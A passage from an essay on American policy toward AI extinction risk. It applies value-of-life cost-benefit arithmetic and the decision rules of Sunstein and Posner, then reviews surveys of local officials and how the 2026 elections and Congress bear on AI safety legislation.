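American regulators normally compare the cost of a rule with the value of preventing the deaths it would avert. They estimate that value from the extra pay people accept for taking small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million for each expected death. Agencies value each death a rule prevents at roughly that amount.

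The United States had about 330 million people at the 2020 census, so at $10 million each their lives are worth $3,300 trillion. Suppose a policy could remove the whole risk of extinction through AI. Its value would depend on which of the college graduates' two median estimates one used, 2% or 1 in 30 million:

0.02 × $3,300 trillion = $66 trillion

(1 / 30,000,000) × $3,300 trillion = $110 million

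The first sum is about two years of American economic output and would justify almost any precaution, while the second is less than the cost of a single large data centre.

The two sums differ by a factor of 600,000, all of which comes from the probability, and refining the calculation doesn't change that. Counting the rest of humanity or future generations makes both sums larger by the same factor, and discounting a loss in 2100 at 3% a year makes both about nine times smaller. The figure of $10 million per life is also doubtful for large risks. It implies that each American would pay $200,000 to remove a 2% chance of death, and most families don't have $200,000 for each member.

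Cass Sunstein has warned that fear leads governments to overreact to tiny risks, and has also written about cases in which nobody knows the probability. He rejects the simple precautionary principle, under which governments should act against any serious danger even without proof. Precautions carry dangers too, so the principle forbids both acting and not acting. For example, strict limits on AI might delay a cure for a disease or let a less careful country take the lead.

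In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein defends a narrower rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of regulating AI is slower economic growth and the worst result of leaving it alone is extinction, maximin favours regulation. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1975 that this rule can be absurd in ordinary life. Someone with a tedious job in New York and an offer of a much better one in Chicago would have to refuse the offer, because the plane might crash. Sunstein therefore reserves maximin mainly for catastrophic dangers whose probability nobody can estimate, and only where the precaution would not cause extreme losses of its own.

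AI arguably meets the first condition, though someone who trusts the superforecasters' 0.38% would disagree. Whether the second is met depends on the policy. A duty to report incidents easily meets it, but a worldwide halt might not if AI would otherwise have prevented a terrible pandemic. The worst outcome would then be a catastrophe with or without the halt, so maximin would give no clear answer.

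Richard Posner, then a federal judge, was more willing to keep calculating. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) he proposed running the analysis backwards when the probability is unknown. Divide what the government spends on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost, and the result is the reduction in probability at which the spending breaks even. For the American AI testing centre, counting only American lives, this is

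$10 million / $3,300 trillion ≈ 1 in 330 million

The centre is worth its budget if a year of its work lowers the chance of extinction by more than that. People can then argue about whether such a small reduction is plausible, which is easier than agreeing on the size of the risk. By the same calculation, a proposed law that cost the economy $1 billion would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 3.3 million to be worthwhile. Someone who believes the 2% estimate would think this easy, since the law would have to remove only one part in 66,000 of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 30 million would think it impossible, because even removing the whole risk would not be enough.

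Officials can use Posner's method to work out what they would have to believe to justify a budget, but a low budget doesn't show their actual beliefs. They may think that the risk is tiny, that more money would achieve nothing, or that voters care more about other things.

### What officials believe

Surveys of officials are much rarer than surveys of the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected members of American county, city and township governments. The first questioned 524 officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the second questioned 504 in May and June 2023, after it.

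| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI (all) | 56% | 74% |
| The same, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| The same, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

An 18-point rise is about three times the margin of error for samples of this size. Hatz and colleagues drew a new sample each time, so the figures don't show whether individual officials changed their minds. The second sample contained slightly more Republicans, but that should have lowered support. The researchers cannot rule out influences other than ChatGPT, and the extinction statement came out during the second survey.

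The officials worried mostly about harms short of catastrophe. Across both years, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. But 56% thought it would make war between great powers more likely, and many others said they didn't know. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but disagreed more about what the government should do.

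More than half of the local councillors surveyed did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and most did not expect to have to make any in the next few years. Such councillors are likely to rely on specialists, as Haas would predict, or on their party's position. The survey is a poor guide to what members of Congress think now, because it predates the laws and incidents of 2025 and 2026 and because local councillors don't write rules for the most advanced models.

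### Whether voters move legislators

Politicians respond to public opinion at least some of the time. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave a random half of the state's House members the results for their districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. But in 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls with national policy on nearly 1,800 questions, and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for the wishes of rich people and organised interests. Both findings could apply to AI safety, because the public's worry is easy to understand and the industry is wealthy.

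Nobody has run an experiment like New Mexico's on AI catastrophe. The clearest sign of voters moving politicians concerns data centres. Talking Points Memo describes Republican candidates backing away from them as opposition grew. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the cost of supplying data centres with power, but would do nothing about extinction. Its sponsors had introduced it in September, before the election, but few senators wanted to oppose it afterwards.

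Election results reveal less about AI itself. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a *New York Times* and Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue when they could give any answer. The funding group Public First, which wants stricter rules, supported 17 candidates for Congress, and 10 won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its rival, Leading the Future, which opposes stricter rules, supported 48, and 41 won. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. In June it had helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a congressional primary, and legislators may remember that defeat longer than any poll.

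Pressure from voters may also work by changing what politicians think is safe to propose. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new caucus on AI safety after the election. The new versions of all three frontier bills leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and his co-writers call a remarkable shift. Nat Purser, who lobbies for mandatory audits, told AP that she had become more hopeful about federal rules because the public was more engaged and states were passing laws. This evidence is only suggestive, because the incidents, the warnings and the election all came within five months, which makes their effects hard to separate.

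Concern alone doesn't secure enough votes in Congress either. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 259 in the House. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who advocates strong action, writes that getting 60 Senate votes is probably achievable but overriding a veto would be very hard at today's level of concern.

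He suggests that Congress could also attach AI provisions to bills that have to pass. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law this way, as a few pages in the annual defence bill, when hardly any voters were asking for it.
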